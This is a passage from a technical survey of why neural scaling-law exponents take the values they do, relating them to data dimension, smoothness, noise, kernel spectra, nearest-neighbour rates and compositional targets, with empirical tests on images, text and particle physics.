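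A small amount of noise may not affect the curve for a long time. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, derived a single rate that covers every noise level. For noise of variance σ², and again leaving out constants, the smallest squared error that a learner can guarantee is

n^(−2s/d) + (σ²/n)^(2s/(2s+d))

as long as the second term is below 1. The terms are equal at n = σ^(−d/s). If σ is 0.1, d is 16 and s is 2, this happens at 100 million examples. With s = 1 it happens at 10^16, so nobody would ever see the noisy rate. The switch makes the curve flatter, and a power law fitted across it would have an exponent between the two.

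Text is very noisy in this sense, so the noisy formula is more natural for the data exponents of language models. The noise-free formula still applies to size exponents, since unlimited data average the noise away. If the size exponent is a = 2s/d, the data exponent should be a/(1 + a), which is slightly smaller. Contrary to this expectation, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) note in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* that measured data exponents are nearly always slightly larger than size exponents. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 0.28 for data and 0.34 for size, which is the expected order, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses it. Differences this small are probably within the uncertainty of the fits.

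Stone's theorem concerns inputs that fill a d-dimensional region. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that deep networks can attain the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the inputs have many coordinates but lie on a set of low dimension d. This supports using this intrinsic dimension in the formula. But the theorem applies to the network with the smallest training error in a suitable class, and does not show that ordinary training finds that network. Logarithmic factors can also have a large effect when the exponent is this small. With s = 1 and ten dimensions, an older type of bound with an extra factor of (ln n)⁴ increases with n until n passes 10 billion.

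### One exponent, several dimensions

Because the formula depends on smoothness and noise, a measured exponent alone does not determine d. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) converts published exponents with d = 2/α, whereas Sharma and Kaplan would use d = 4/α. Solving Stone's formula for d with s = 2 gives d = 4/α − 4. The next table applies all three formulas to data exponents reported for language models.

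| Data exponent | d = 2/α | d = 4/α | d = 4/α − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 21 | 42 | 38 |
| 0.28 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.37 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 5 | 11 | 7 |

The implied dimension of text ranges from 5 to 42. Much of this range comes from different treatments of the irreducible loss, and a factor of two comes from the assumed accuracy of the local fit. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* describes its values as order-of-magnitude estimates. A convincing test must therefore fix the smoothness, the noise and the error floor before it compares dimensions.

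### From dimension to a kernel's eigenvalues

For kernel methods, the same relation between dimension and error follows from a different calculation. The similarity function K breaks down into components:

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

The functions φ are uncorrelated over the data, and the numbers λ, called eigenvalues, are in decreasing order. A kernel method learns the components with large eigenvalues from few examples and needs many more to learn the others.

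The dimension determines how many components there are of each degree of fineness. Take data spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube whose opposite faces join up, so that leaving through one face means re-entering through the other, and let K depend only on the difference between two points. The components are then waves with a whole-number frequency in each direction. About q^d of them have frequencies up to q, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/d). If K has t continuous derivatives, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency q can be at most about q^(−(d+t)), since rapid waves with more weight would make K rougher. Substituting i^(1/d) for q gives

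λᵢ ≤ constant · i^(−(1+t/d))

Bahri and colleagues cite a theorem that extends this limit to smooth kernels on d-dimensional spaces in general.

The next step leads from eigenvalues to the loss. Suppose that λᵢ falls as i^(−(1+α)), that the target is a random combination in which the i-th component has variance λᵢ, and that n noise-free examples are enough to learn the first n components. The loss is then the variance of all the others:

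λₙ₊₁ + λₙ₊₂ + … ≈ ∫ i^(−(1+α)) di from n to infinity = n^(−α)/α

If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+α)), summing those beyond the first n gives a loss that falls as n^(−α). This assumes that the learner fits exactly the first n components, which is a good approximation only for large α. For smaller α, Bahri and colleagues reach the same exponent with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. In their model, limiting the number of random features M instead of the number of examples also gives this exponent.

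If the eigenvalues fall no faster than the smoothness of K requires, α is t/d. A typical target in this construction has about t/2 derivatives. Setting s = t/2 gives an exponent of 2s/d, the same as in the noise-free calculation with cubes. The result also applies to very wide networks in the NTK limit, because they train as kernel methods.

Noise has the same effect here as in Stone's theorem. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, found that with the best settings an exponent of A for small samples becomes A/(1 + A) for large ones, which is 2s/(2s + d) when A = 2s/d. They also showed that noise explains why earlier papers had reported different exponents for kernel methods. One proposed explanation had been that some papers analysed typical cases and others the worst case, but the two kinds of analysis agree. Cui and colleagues also found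 that a kernel method that fits noisy examples almost exactly, without a penalty on complicated fits, stops improving at an excess error of about σ². The theorems of Bahri and colleagues, which require an exact fit, therefore do not extend to noisy data.

Their formulas also show that the eigenvalues alone do not determine the exponent. If the variance of the target's i-th component falls as i^(−(1+A)), the noise-free exponent is A, up to a maximum of twice the power with which the eigenvalues fall. The eigenvalues determine the order in which the method learns the components, but they determine the exponent in the calculation above only because the variances of the target's components match them. Two tasks with the same data and kernel can therefore have different exponents. A power law also does not require a data manifold of finite dimension d. Cui and colleagues obtain power-law learning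 curves by assuming Gaussian features with infinitely many coordinates, whose variances fall as a power of their rank.

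## Tests of the predicted link between dimension and exponent

Testing the theory requires a value of d that does not come from the exponent. Researchers have obtained one by building or choosing data with a known number of coordinates, or by estimating d from the distances between data points.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The most common estimator is TwoNN (two nearest neighbours), which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each data point it takes the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other points and forms the ratio r₂/r₁. Suppose that the points lie scattered evenly in this small region. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds a number μ when the nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, which has a share μ^(−d) of the volume. Therefore

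P(ratio > μ) = μ^(−d), that is, d = −ln P(ratio > μ) / ln μ

Researchers compute the ratio at every point, plot −ln P(ratio > μ) against ln μ, and take the slope as d. The density of the points cancels out, so it only has to be roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour.

At high d, the ratios are close to 1, which gives the method little information to use. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100. Neighbours are also so far away that most neighbourhoods extend past the edge of the data, and the density is not constant.

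Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, tested the estimator on 2,000 points from flat sets of known dimension. It gave 1.94 for two dimensions, 5.03 for five and 7.50 for eight. Sharma and Kaplan tested TwoNN in up to 128 dimensions and found it quite reliable up to about 20. Above that, its estimates were usually too low, and using more points did not always bring them closer to the true value. It did better on tori, which have no edges because their coordinates wrap around, and was still reasonably accurate at around 100 dimensions.

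### Teachers with a chosen number of inputs

In their main experiment, Sharma and Kaplan trained student networks of various sizes to imitate a teacher network with random weights, which computes a function of 2 to 19 inputs. The students received fresh random inputs at every step, so the data were unlimited and the loss curves give the exponent for network size, a. The theory predicts that 4/a equals the dimension, d. To measure d, they applied TwoNN to 12,000 vectors of activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) from the last hidden layer of each trained student.

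The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/a, both for cross-entropy and for squared error. The number of inputs, which the experimenters set by hand, was also proportional to 1/a, but with a factor of about 5.5, so it fits the formula less well than the dimension measured inside the students. Errors in TwoNN cannot explain this, because the factor of 5.5 involves no estimate of dimension. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers often compute rather simple functions. They generated 5,000 teachers, kept the one whose output was least like a straight line along each input, and repeated the experiment with up to nine inputs. The factor fell to 4.6. They chose the teacher without using the exponents, so the selection did not guarantee this result.

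Two further tests examined the mechanism. The first used the prediction that the exponent is 2p/d when the loss is the deviation raised to the power p, and the result matched for a teacher with d of about 7. The second summed the outputs of separate teachers with 3 + 3, 3 + 3 + 3 or 3 + 6 inputs. The measured dimensions were close to the totals of 6, 9 and 9, but 4/a stayed close to the dimension of the largest single group, as the theory predicts when a network can learn the parts separately. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the theory specified the departure from 4/d in advance. It also means that even a perfectly accurate measurement of d can be three times too large for predicting the exponent.

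*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* varied the number of examples instead of the size of the student, and compared 4/α directly with the number of inputs. The two agreed closely, which supports the formula for data exponents without relying on a dimension estimator.

The prediction failed on at least one artificial task. Kam and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark in which networks learned a function of one variable. The measured exponent was 1, well below the predicted lower bound of 4. A fit with well-placed straight pieces would have improved much faster, so the result counts against the conjecture that training finds such a fit.

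### Photographs

On CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan found that 4/a matched the measured dimension quite well for small convolutional networks, with about 5,000 to 70,000 parameters. They kept the networks small to limit overfitting, but even the smallest had a gap between training and test loss, so the experiments did not meet the theory's requirement of effectively unlimited data. On three other image collections, the power laws were less clear. For larger networks on CIFAR-10, one group had reported an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and another a dimension of about 8. These values fit the predicted exponent of 4/d, but they come from different networks.

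Bahri and colleagues call the relation "less clear" for data exponents on standard image collections. When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories, the error depended on the number of categories, but the exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the pictures of CIFAR-10 changed the exponent considerably. The exponent also differed between datasets. The researchers infer that networks may largely be learning the shape of the input data, whatever the task.

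This fits poorly with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the relevant manifold depends on the task. A more modest explanation is that merging classes removes only some of the boundaries between them. If errors occur mainly near boundaries, the change lowers the constant in the power law but not the exponent, as it would for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The noise experiment is harder to interpret. Noise spreads the pictures out in every pixel direction, which raises d, but it also makes some pictures impossible to classify, and the resulting error floor can flatten the curve by itself.

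### Text

For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension d in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. They used the final-layer activations at the last token of 10,000 different texts and found that d was at least 90. The size exponent a is 0.076, so 4/a ≈ 53. The inequality a ≥ 4/d therefore holds, but equality would predict an exponent of 0.044 or less.

The same network can satisfy or violate the inequality, depending on which activations go into the estimate of dimension. Using the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension of about 7, for which the theory would require an exponent of at least 0.57, far above the measured value. They conclude that a single dimension may not describe the data well. The first attention layer gave a dimension between 50 and 80, a range that includes 53, but they did not count this as support because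 activations that early do not contain everything the model uses to predict the next token.

*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) reports much closer agreement with a different formula. It proves upper bounds on the error of transformers whose inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold. If the target is only Lipschitz, the bounds have a size exponent of 2/d and a data exponent of 2/(2 + d), which is Stone's rate for s = 1. Here too, the theorem does not show that ordinary training attains this rate.

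They then trained networks with 125 million parameters on web text, simple stories and computer code, and estimated d for each collection. The measured data exponents were within 0.02 of the predictions. Size exponents, which they took from public model families, agreed less well. The estimated dimension hardly changed with network size or context length.

A margin of 0.02 is fairly demanding. If the exponent is 0.1, it restricts d to between about 15 and 23, and the rival formula 4/d would give 0.22 at d = 18. But the margin is small compared with the uncertainty about irreducible loss, which moved the data exponents for text from 0.095 to 0.37. The 2/(2 + d) formula and the GPT-2 measurement also can't both be right about text of this kind, unless the bound is far from tight. At d = 90, the formula gives an exponent of 0.022, whereas the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured would need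 a d of about 19.

### Particle collisions with a known dimension

In some real physics problems, d is known exactly. The probability of each outcome of a particle collision depends on the squared amplitude, which takes a lot of computation to calculate. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict it from the momenta of the particles. Each outgoing particle has three components of momentum, and the conservation of energy and momentum fixes four numbers, so d = 3n − 4 for n outgoing particles. The training values contain almost no noise, so there is no floor to subtract.

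The table gives the data exponents for fully connected networks with 10,000 to a million parameters and up to about a million examples.

| Outgoing particles | d | 4/d | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (W and Z bosons) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.59–1.74 |
| 2 (Z boson and gluon) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96–2.24 |
| 3 (two top quarks and a Higgs boson) | 5 | 0.80 | 1.81–1.93 |
| 3 (four other processes) | 5 | 0.80 | 1.22–1.46 |
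| 4 (three processes) | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93–1.03 |
| 5 (Z boson and four gluons) | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77–0.79 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises, as the theory predicts, but for three or more particles it is 1.5 to 2.4 times 4/d. Bahl and colleagues expected it to exceed 4/d because networks can capture the target's curvature around each example, not just fit straight pieces. Smoothness can account for the size of the excess. With s = 4, the noise-free formula 2s/d gives 1.6, 1.0 and 0.73 for the three higher dimensions, close to most of the measurements, although this value of s was chosen after the measurements were known.

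Problems of the same dimension can also have different exponents. Among the five processes with d = 5, the one with top quarks has an exponent of about 1.9, and the other four average about 1.3. Some of this difference may come from data preparation, since the networks learned the raw amplitude for the top-quark process and its logarithm for the others. The exponent also varies with the network. A transformer that respects the symmetries of relativity had an exponent of 1.30 on the top-quark process and 0.91 on the one with five outgoing particles, where the simpler networks had about 1.9 and 0.77. Bahl and colleagues attribute the transformer's low exponent on the top-quark process to poorly tuned training settings. If they are right, a measured exponent depends partly on how carefully the experimenters tuned the network.

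The exponent for the process with a W and a Z boson falls below the bound. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the cause is sharp peaks in the amplitude, where a network cannot follow the target's slope. The process with a Z boson and a gluon has milder peaks and a larger exponent, which supports this explanation, but the comparison covers only two cases.

Treating the bound as the exponent can lead to a large overestimate of the data needed. For a process with two photons and two gluons, Bahl and colleagues used two short training runs to estimate the exponent, 0.94, and predicted that an error of 0.001 would take 17,000 examples. A full set of runs confirmed this prediction. Extrapolating from the same starting point with the bound, 4/d = 0.5, gives 560,000 examples, about 30 times too many.

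### A plausible dimension where there is no manifold

An estimator can also return a dimension for data that do not have one. Kam and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. In one exact solution, the network represents the p numbers as equally spaced points on a circle. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then equally far away, so the ratio r₂/r₁ is 1 everywhere, its logarithm is zero, and the TwoNN formula divides zero by zero. More generally, they prove that TwoNN is undefined on any finite set where distance-preserving moves, such as rotations, can take any point to any other.

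Adding a little random noise breaks the ties, and the estimator then returns a number, but that number reflects the noise. For p = 47, the estimate was 65 with noise of size 0.001, 6.5 with 0.01 and 1.76 with 0.1. For a genuine two-dimensional torus, the same noise levels gave 2.07, 2.32 and 3.75. In a trained network with perfect test accuracy, TwoNN returned a dimension of 68 for vectors that have only 64 coordinates.

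The loss did not follow a power law either. Kam and colleagues trained networks of 14 widths for each of eight primes. An exponential decline towards a floor explained 98% to 99.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 86% to 91% for a power law with a floor. Fitting a power law anyway gives size exponents between 2.9 and 4.2. Since the task has two inputs, a natural guess for d is 2, and the theory then requires an exponent of at least 2. The fitted exponents thus appear to satisfy the inequality, even though the loss does not follow a power law and the data do not come from a manifold.

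Photographs and sentences do not form perfectly regular patterns, so the proof does not apply to them directly. But Kam and colleagues recommend two checks that work on any data. The first is to look at the distribution of the ratios, and the second is to see whether the estimate stays the same when the scale of measurement changes. The GPT-2 activations do badly on the second check, since their estimated dimension is 7 within one passage and more than 90 across passages.

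### Dimension as a product of training

Most of these estimates come from the activations of trained networks, so the direction of causation is unclear. Training may teach a network to discard variation that does not matter for the task. A network that learns well would then have both a low measured dimension and a large exponent, but the low dimension would not explain the large exponent. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the best architectures will have the smallest d, and cite earlier work in which more accurate image classifiers had lower-dimensional activations. That correlation is consistent either with low dimension improving accuracy or with better learning lowering the dimension.

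Some evidence suggests that the estimates reflect the data. In the teacher-student experiments, the measured dimension rose by only about 10% from the smallest student to the largest, while the loss fell greatly. In the particle study, where the true dimension is known, TwoNN estimated it well from the last hidden layer once a network had about 10,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, though deviations were somewhat larger at high d.

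In a language model, the estimated dimension depends on the layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the dimension peaks in the middle layers. Sharma and Kaplan have a reason for choosing the last layer, but in image classifiers that layer also has the smallest estimated dimension, and so the largest predicted exponent.

The circularity disappears when the activations themselves are the data to be approximated. Zaher and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. They analysed 844 autoencoders from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 language models. The dimension and curvature of a layer's activations helped predict how fast the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, even for layers left out of the fit. On 150 artificial manifolds,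 the dimension governed this rate, and the curvature governed the error that remained with the largest dictionary. These exponents measure how the autoencoders' error falls with dictionary size, not how the language model's loss falls with more training text.

The same relation appears in k-means, which uses no neural network and replaces each data point with the nearest of k centres. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the resulting error closely follows a power of k on its test datasets, and estimates the dimension d as two divided by the exponent.

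Measuring d in the raw inputs would avoid the problem of training, but distances between pixels include lighting and background, which may be irrelevant to the task, and raw text has no obvious distance measure. The d in the theory is the dimension of the relevant features, and the usual way to find those features in photographs and text is to train a network.

### Free smoothness and a one-sided prediction

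Even an accurate estimate of d would not determine the exponent, because the formula also depends on how smooth the target is. The teacher-student experiments support 4/d, and Havrilla and Liao's text experiments support 2/(2 + d), while most of the particle data lie closer to 8/d. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* adds 4h/d for rough targets, where h is 1 for a smooth function and about 1/3 for the velocity in a turbulent fluid. If researchers choose the smoothness after measuring the exponent, they can make almost any dimension fit.

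Measuring two exponents for the same task makes the prediction testable again, since both should imply the same smoothness. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) estimates d from hidden layers, then infers the smoothness once from the curve for model size and once from the curve for data. The two values differ slightly. According to the paper, this is expected because the curves probe different parts of the error. If so, the fitted smoothness depends partly on something other than the target, whereas the formulas assume it is a property of the target alone.

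Treating 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent makes the theory even harder to refute, because overestimating d makes the inequality easier to satisfy. However, a lower bound cannot show that progress will be slow. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* puts the dimension of language data at around 100 and argues that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. That follows only if the exponent equals 4/d. But Sharma and Kaplan's sum of three teachers had an exponent about three times what its total dimension implied, and the particle networks with eight or more dimensions had exponents about twice 4/d.

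## What is proved about nearest neighbours, kernels and lookup tables

Havrilla and Liao derived a data exponent of 2/(2 + d) for transformers learning Lipschitz targets, and it came within 0.02 of their measurements on text. But nearest neighbours have the same exponent, as do several other methods without layers or learned features, so the agreement is evidence about the dimension of text rather than about transformers.

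### How nearest neighbours adapt to the dimension

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) learner predicts the average value of the k training examples closest to a new point. Averaging k noisy values leaves a squared error proportional to 1/k. By the same reasoning as for the nearest neighbour, the k-th is at a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), and a Lipschitz target changes at most in proportion to that distance. Leaving out constants,

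squared error ≈ 1/k + (k/n)^(2/d)

The terms are equal at k = n^(2/(2+d)), where the error is n^(−2/(2+d)). With a million examples, the best k is about 100 in four dimensions, with an error of about 0.01, and about 5 in sixteen dimensions, with an error of about 0.2.

Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that a rule for choosing k can attain the rate above, up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing or estimating d. For each new point, the rule goes through the neighbours in order of distance and stops where the squared distance to the k-th neighbour exceeds a noise term proportional to 1/k. Where the data are low-dimensional, neighbours are close, so the rule averages many of them.

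The d in this theorem describes how quickly the probability inside a ball shrinks with the radius, and it may differ from one region to another. Data vectors with at most d nonzero coordinates count as d-dimensional, however many coordinates they have. A curve that winds so densely that it seems to fill a room counts as one-dimensional once the neighbours are close enough. Kpotufe also proved a matching lower bound. If balls of radius r have probability proportional to r^d everywhere, no learner, including a neural network, can guarantee a faster rate for all Lipschitz functions. A network can therefore have a better exponent than nearest neighbours only on targets with more structure than the Lipschitz condition requires.

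Kpotufe cites earlier work that found that the rates of kernel regression and tree-based regression also depend only on intrinsic dimension. Kernel regression averages the training values with weights that decrease with distance. Tree-based regression cuts the input space into cells and predicts one value in each.

Sparse regions cause difficulties for the simplest version of k-NN. Zhao and Lai (2019), in *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, studied classifiers that use the same k at every point. These attain the minimax rate if the data fill a bounded region and the density stays clear of zero. Otherwise, a k that suits the dense regions reaches too far in the sparse ones. Suppose that the share of inputs where the density is below t is proportional to t^b, and that the label probability passes smoothly through one half at the boundary between classes.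 Zhao and Lai's exponent for the excess error is then the smaller of

b/(1 + b) and 4b/(bd + 4b + 2)

In 16 dimensions the exponent is 0.20 when there are no sparse regions (b is very large) and 0.18 when b is 1. When b is 0.1, it is 0.09 in both 16 and two dimensions. So a large share of rare inputs can make the exponent small even when the dimension is low. Zhao and Lai repaired the method by using a larger k where more training points lie within a fixed distance, but the best setting of their rule depends on d.

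All of these rates depend on the learner's distance measure. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels and a network insensitive to irrelevant detail could both follow n^(−2/(2+d)), but with different values of d.

### A learner that only memorises

A lookup table does not even use distances. In Hutter's model, each example is an item with a fixed label, and item i turns up with frequency θᵢ. The learner stores every item it has seen, and it errs exactly when the next item is new. As with the rare plant species, item i contributes θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n to the expected error, so

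error = θ₁(1 − θ₁)^n + θ₂(1 − θ₂)^n + …

After n examples, the table almost certainly contains the items much more frequent than 1/n and lacks those much rarer, so the error is roughly the total frequency of the items rarer than 1/n.

In many kinds of data, frequency falls as a power of rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Suppose that θᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+a)). It drops below 1/n at a rank of about n^(1/(1+a)), and the frequencies beyond rank R add up to a constant times R^(−a). Substituting this rank for R gives

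error ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

For a = 0.1, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. The lookup table gets about 60% of new items wrong after 1,000 examples, 32% after a million and 17% after a billion. Halving the error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.095 for language models, so a lookup table, which cannot generalise at all, can reproduce their exponent if the items have the right frequencies.

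The table can also reproduce the curve for model size. If it has unlimited data but room for only M items, its error is lowest when it stores the M most frequent ones, and that error is proportional to M^(−a). The size exponent is therefore a, and the data exponent is a/(1 + a). The same relation came earlier from treating the number of parameters as the complexity of a model. It holds here because the M-th item has a frequency of about M^(−(1+a)), so it takes about M^(1+a) examples to appear.

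If item frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Noisy labels leave the small exponent unchanged, because the table can average over repeated appearances of an item. The noise adds a floor to the error and, for squared error, a term proportional to 1/n that soon becomes negligible. But for nearest neighbours, noise lowers the exponent.

Hutter also tried real word frequencies, from the first 20,469 words of a book. They followed Zipf's law closely, but with a ≈ 0, which would make the exponent roughly zero as well. With a = 0 the frequencies of an unlimited vocabulary would add up to infinity, so the law cannot hold at every rank. The learning curve was roughly a power law over a middle range and then fell faster, as it must when the vocabulary is finite. Word frequencies alone therefore do not explain the exponents of language models. If the items are larger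 than words, their frequencies have to be measured separately.

Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning and does not know whether the relation a/(1 + a) holds outside it. One gap is that photographs and long passages of text hardly ever repeat exactly. A table could handle them by grouping similar inputs into cells, but the best cell size shrinks as the data grow, which makes the learner more like nearest neighbours than a fixed table.

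### Random features and the covariance of the data

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. The hidden weights keep their random starting values, so the model does not learn features. In 2022 Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved a model of this kind mathematically. Their inputs have many underlying coordinates, the variance of the i-th coordinate falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the target is a linear function of these coordinates.

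With M random features and n examples, the model can learn roughly the first M or n coordinates, whichever is smaller. As in the kernel calculation, the loss is the variance of the remaining coordinates, so it falls as M^(−α) or n^(−α), and it levels off when the underlying coordinates run out. Large language models show similar power laws in both parameters and data.

Results for nearest neighbours, lookup tables and random features all suggest that power laws come mainly from the data. On this view, natural data contain ever finer detail, and learners first pick up the details that explain the most variance. A larger model or sample lets them also pick up details that explain less. The architecture affects the constant in the power law, and a poor enough architecture may not follow the power law at all.

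A power law does not explain why networks acquire capabilities. The random-feature calculation uses only the covariances of the data, meaning how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. If a body of text were replaced with random noise that had the same covariances, a model trained on the noise would have a similar loss curve. It would not learn to translate or write programs, because the noise contains no examples of either. These capabilities must therefore depend on structure in the data that the covariances do not capture.

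The argument shows that a straight line on a logarithmic plot is not evidence of understanding. It explains the exponents less well, because the covariances of the raw data can give the wrong exponent. In photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. A picture has about q² waves with frequencies up to q, so the i-th wave has a squared frequency proportional to i and a variance proportional to 1/i. This corresponds to α = 0, for which the loss in the random-feature calculation would fall only logarithmically, but image classifiers have exponents of 0.3 and more. The exponent depends on the covariances of the features after nonlinear processing, and these depend on more than the covariances of the pixels.

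Maloney and colleagues also assumed Gaussian data, which have no structure beyond their covariances. Their result proves that a power law can arise without further structure. Such structure can still change the exponent, and for one family of targets it can do so by a great deal.

### Targets composed of simpler functions

The family consists of composed functions, such as the four-variable example of Michaud and colleagues. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that suitable deep networks learn such functions at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the data. If each function in one stage of the composition has at most t inputs and s derivatives, that stage contributes a squared error of

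n^(−2s/(2s+t))

and the slowest stage determines the overall rate, up to logarithmic factors. (Rough later stages reduce the effective s of the earlier ones.) This is Stone's rate with d replaced by t, the number of inputs of a component. No learner of any kind can guarantee a faster rate for these targets.

Take a target with 16 inputs that first adds them up and then applies a Lipschitz function h to the total:

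F(x) = h(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆)

The sum is perfectly smooth and takes very little data to learn, and h has one input, so the exponent is 2/3. Schmidt-Hieber compared this with wavelet series estimators, which write the target as a weighted sum of fixed, localised waves and calculate each weight as an average over the data. The exponent for these estimators on the same targets is at most 2/(2 + 16), or 0.11. Halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data with the network and at least 512 times as much with wavelets.

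Because of the logarithmic factor, the guarantee shows this advantage only at larger sample sizes. The network's bound is proportional to n^(−2/3)·(ln n)³, which is about 0.26 at a million examples, while the wavelet rate, n^(−1/9), is about 0.22. At a billion examples, the network's figure is about 0.009 and the wavelet figure is 0.1. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that most of the logarithms come from the proof rather than the network.

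### Which learners are slower

Wavelets with fixed weights are not a strong competitor, but later theorems cover much more. Suzuki and Akiyama (2020), in *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent*, considered every learner whose prediction has the form

f(x) = y₁w₁(x) + … + yₙwₙ(x)

where the y's are the training labels and the weights w may depend in any way on the inputs but not on the labels. They call such learners linear. Kernel ridge regression (a kernel method with a penalty on large coefficients) is linear for any fixed kernel, including the NTK. Random-feature models trained in the same way are linear too, as is k-NN, even with Kpotufe's rule, since the rule looks only at distances. A decision tree that uses the labels to choose its cuts is not linear, so the theorem does not apply to it.

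If a linear learner is trained on labels halfway between those of two targets, F and G, its predictions also lie halfway between, so its squared error is at most the average of its errors on F and G. The same reasoning applies to averages of more targets, so its worst-case error over a class of targets is the same as over all averages of those targets. This is a handicap when the averages are much more complicated than the targets. A function that varies along only one direction in a 16-dimensional space is simple, but an average of many such functions, each with its own direction, can be nearly as complicated as any function of 16 variables. A linear learner can't exploit the knowledge that the target varies along only one direction, so it needs as much data as it would to learn the averages.

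Suzuki and Akiyama applied this argument to targets that a very wide two-layer network can represent, with later units contributing less and less. In one example with ten inputs, their trained network has an exponent of 0.75, while no linear learner can exceed about 0.68. As the number of inputs grows, the limit for linear learners falls towards 1/2, while the network's exponent stays at 0.75.

*On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* (Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) proves a similar limit for Gaussian processes, the Bayesian counterpart of kernel methods. The average prediction of a Gaussian process is the prediction of a kernel ridge regression. The target functions in the paper apply a one-variable function to each input, add up the results and apply another one-variable function to the total. The table gives the exponents for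 squared error with 16 inputs when all of the functions are Lipschitz.

| Learner | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| Any Gaussian process | at most 0.53 | at least 3.7 times |
| Gaussian process built from wavelets | at most 0.11 | at least 512 times |

The limit for arbitrary kernels is much weaker than the one for wavelets and never falls below 1/2. Giordano and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is lower, but leave open whether every kernel becomes arbitrarily slow as the number of inputs grows. The advantage proved so far over a well-chosen kernel on these targets is modest.

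Deep Gaussian processes, which feed the outputs of one Gaussian process into the next, also share this advantage with neural networks. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) derives their rates for composed targets, and according to Giordano and colleagues these rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The prior first assigns probabilities to different ways of composing the target and then to the functions within each composition. The theorems therefore separate learners that can discover intermediate functions from those that cannot, such as ordinary kernels and nearest neighbours, which have slower rates.

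Giordano and colleagues also exclude from their limit the common procedure of learning a small set of features and then applying a Gaussian process to them. When the features depend on the labels, the combined learner is no longer linear.

### Whether gradient descent finds the networks

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem assumes a network whose training error is close to the lowest achievable among sparse networks of a suitable size. For the 16-input example with a million observations, that size is on the order of n^(1/3)·ln n nonzero weights, or about 1,400. The proof shows that such a network exists and that minimising the training error over this class is enough to get the fast rate. It does not show that gradient descent would find the network, and ordinary training does not restrict the number of nonzero weights in this way. The theorem also implies that if training stops well above the minimum,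 the error on new data is proportional to the remaining gap in training error, and the fast rate is lost.

Suzuki and Akiyama analyse a training procedure that adds random noise to every gradient step and penalises large weights. After enough steps, the network behaves like a random draw from a Bayesian posterior distribution and does not get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the number of steps required may be exponential in n, so their description of the algorithm as tractable seems generous. Their analysis also covers only two-layer networks, so it shows the benefit of learning features but not of depth.

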